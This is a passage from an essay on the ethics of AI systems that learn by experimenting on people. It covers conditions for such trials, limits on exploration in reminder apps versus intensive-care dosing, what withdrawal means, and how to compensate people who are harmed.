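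- **Avoiding harm:** there is no other reasonable way to learn; researchers monitor risks while protecting privacy; they can and will change or stop the experiment; they contain the risks; they expand gradually; they keep the set-up flexible so that society does not get locked into the technology; and they do not undermine people's ability to recover from shocks.
- **Doing good:** it is reasonable to expect social benefits, and it is clear who is responsible for what.
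- **Respecting autonomy:** subjects know about the experiment, a democratically legitimate body approves it, subjects can influence it, and they can withdraw.
- **Justice:** vulnerable people stay out of the experiment, get extra protection or benefit particularly from it; hazards and benefits are fairly distributed; and any harm is reversible or, failing that, compensated.

Emanuel's list works best when researchers know who the participants are and can ask each of them for consent. Van de Poel replaces individual consent with information, democratic approval and some influence over the experiment, so his list is better suited to public roads. He also puts more weight on containing risks and expanding gradually, which matters for software that can reach millions of people overnight. But his list has no separate condition of scientific validity, so a company could meet most of his conditions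 and still expose people to risk in a trial too badly designed to answer its question.

The lists lead to very different rules for a system that learns which reminders to send and one that learns drug doses in intensive care:

| Issue | Reminders to walk or brush teeth | Drug doses in intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Other ways to learn | Simulation first, but people's reactions require a real trial | Simulation, past records and shadow mode first |
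| Agreement | A short, clear explanation when someone joins | Informed consent from the patient or a representative, with special rules for emergencies |
| Limits on exploration | A cap on messages, and none while driving | Only doses that competent doctors would seriously consider for that patient |
| Oversight | Approval of the general method, then routine checks | Full ethical review and an independent committee that can stop the trial |
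| Fair distribution | Check whether some groups get more useless messages | Monitor deaths and injuries in each vulnerable group |

The reminder system can explore fairly freely because its mistakes are mild and people can switch it off. Even the strictest moral view discussed here would allow this if the users understood what they were joining.

The intensive care system may also learn on patients, but only where doctors disagree about which dose is better. A patient assigned one of those doses by chance can reasonably expect to do about as well as in ordinary care. The system should not try a dose that every doctor expects to be worse, even if the result could help thousands of later patients. The patient would bear the whole risk, and an unconscious patient could not agree to it. This restriction will sometimes delay or prevent a discovery that would have helped later patients, but they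 have no right to have someone else take such a risk for them without consent.

### Leaving the experiment

Withdrawal is easy to promise, but it can mean several things for a learning system. A patient may want the system to stop exploring on her, to stop learning from her results, or to remove what it has already learned from her. If the system sets drug doses, a hospital can meet the first request by returning those decisions to a doctor, and the second by leaving her later results out of training. Removing her past influence may require retraining the system, and withdrawal cannot remove a drug that is already in her blood.

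People also need a realistic way to leave. In a chapter on homes that double as laboratories, Mollen asks whether the burden of leaving such a study amounts to a penalty. Someone who lives in an experimental house may have to move out to withdraw, and a worker may be unable to stop using an AI system that their employer requires. Where possible, companies should let people leave the experiment and keep the service, for example by giving them a version that has passed its tests and no longer changes.

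Withdrawals can also hide harm, because a treatment will look safer than it is if patients with side effects leave and the hospital deletes their results. In FDA-regulated trials, researchers therefore keep the data they collected before a participant withdrew. A hospital using a learning system could likewise keep such data to monitor safety, but not use it to train the next policy. Participants would need to know this before they joined.

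None of this helps a pedestrian, who can withdraw from a road test only by avoiding the road.

### Paying for the harm

Endörfer argues that contractualists who judge risks beforehand cannot explain what society owes to people who are injured. He imagines Jeb, an Amish farmer who gets no benefit from air travel and loses an arm when a piece of an aeroplane hits him. If fair compensation for the injury is $1 million and Jeb's risk was one in a million, compensation for the risk alone would be $1. Endörfer thinks that offering Jeb so little would be callous, and that judging risks afterwards explains why he should get compensation for the injury itself.

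A defender of judging beforehand could answer that the people under the flight paths would want insurance. They would probably prefer a guarantee of $1 million for anyone injured to $1 each in advance. That preference is a good reason to choose full compensation, but it does not show that paying everyone $1 would wrong Jeb, so Endörfer's objection still has some force. Whichever theory is right, full compensation makes large but unlikely harms easier to justify to the people who face them.

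American federal rules do not generally require researchers to compensate injured participants. In studies with more than minimal risk, researchers only have to tell participants whether compensation is available. The European Union requires its member states to have a compensation system for people injured in drug trials. An injured bystander usually has to rely on ordinary liability law.

It can be impossible to tell who deserves compensation. In the earlier example of 100,000 users, 100 would have had a serious bleed anyway and the system caused ten more. Each of the 110 patients has a 9% chance of being one of the ten. If a court requires each patient to show that the system more likely than not caused her bleed, and no other evidence distinguishes the cases, nobody is compensated. Paying all 110 in full costs 11 times as much as the harm the system did, while paying each of them 9% of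 full compensation leaves the ten it harmed with far too little.

Since 1988, the United States has had a fund, paid for by a tax on each vaccine dose, that can compensate people for vaccine injuries without proof that the manufacturer was at fault. The programme presumes that a vaccine caused certain listed injuries if they appear within a set time. AI developers could pay into a similar fund before starting a high-stakes trial. If each developer's payments rose with the harm its systems caused, developers would also have a financial reason to use safer ways of learning first. But money cannot compensate a person who has died, so a fund cannot justify a trial whose participants had good reason to refuse the risk.
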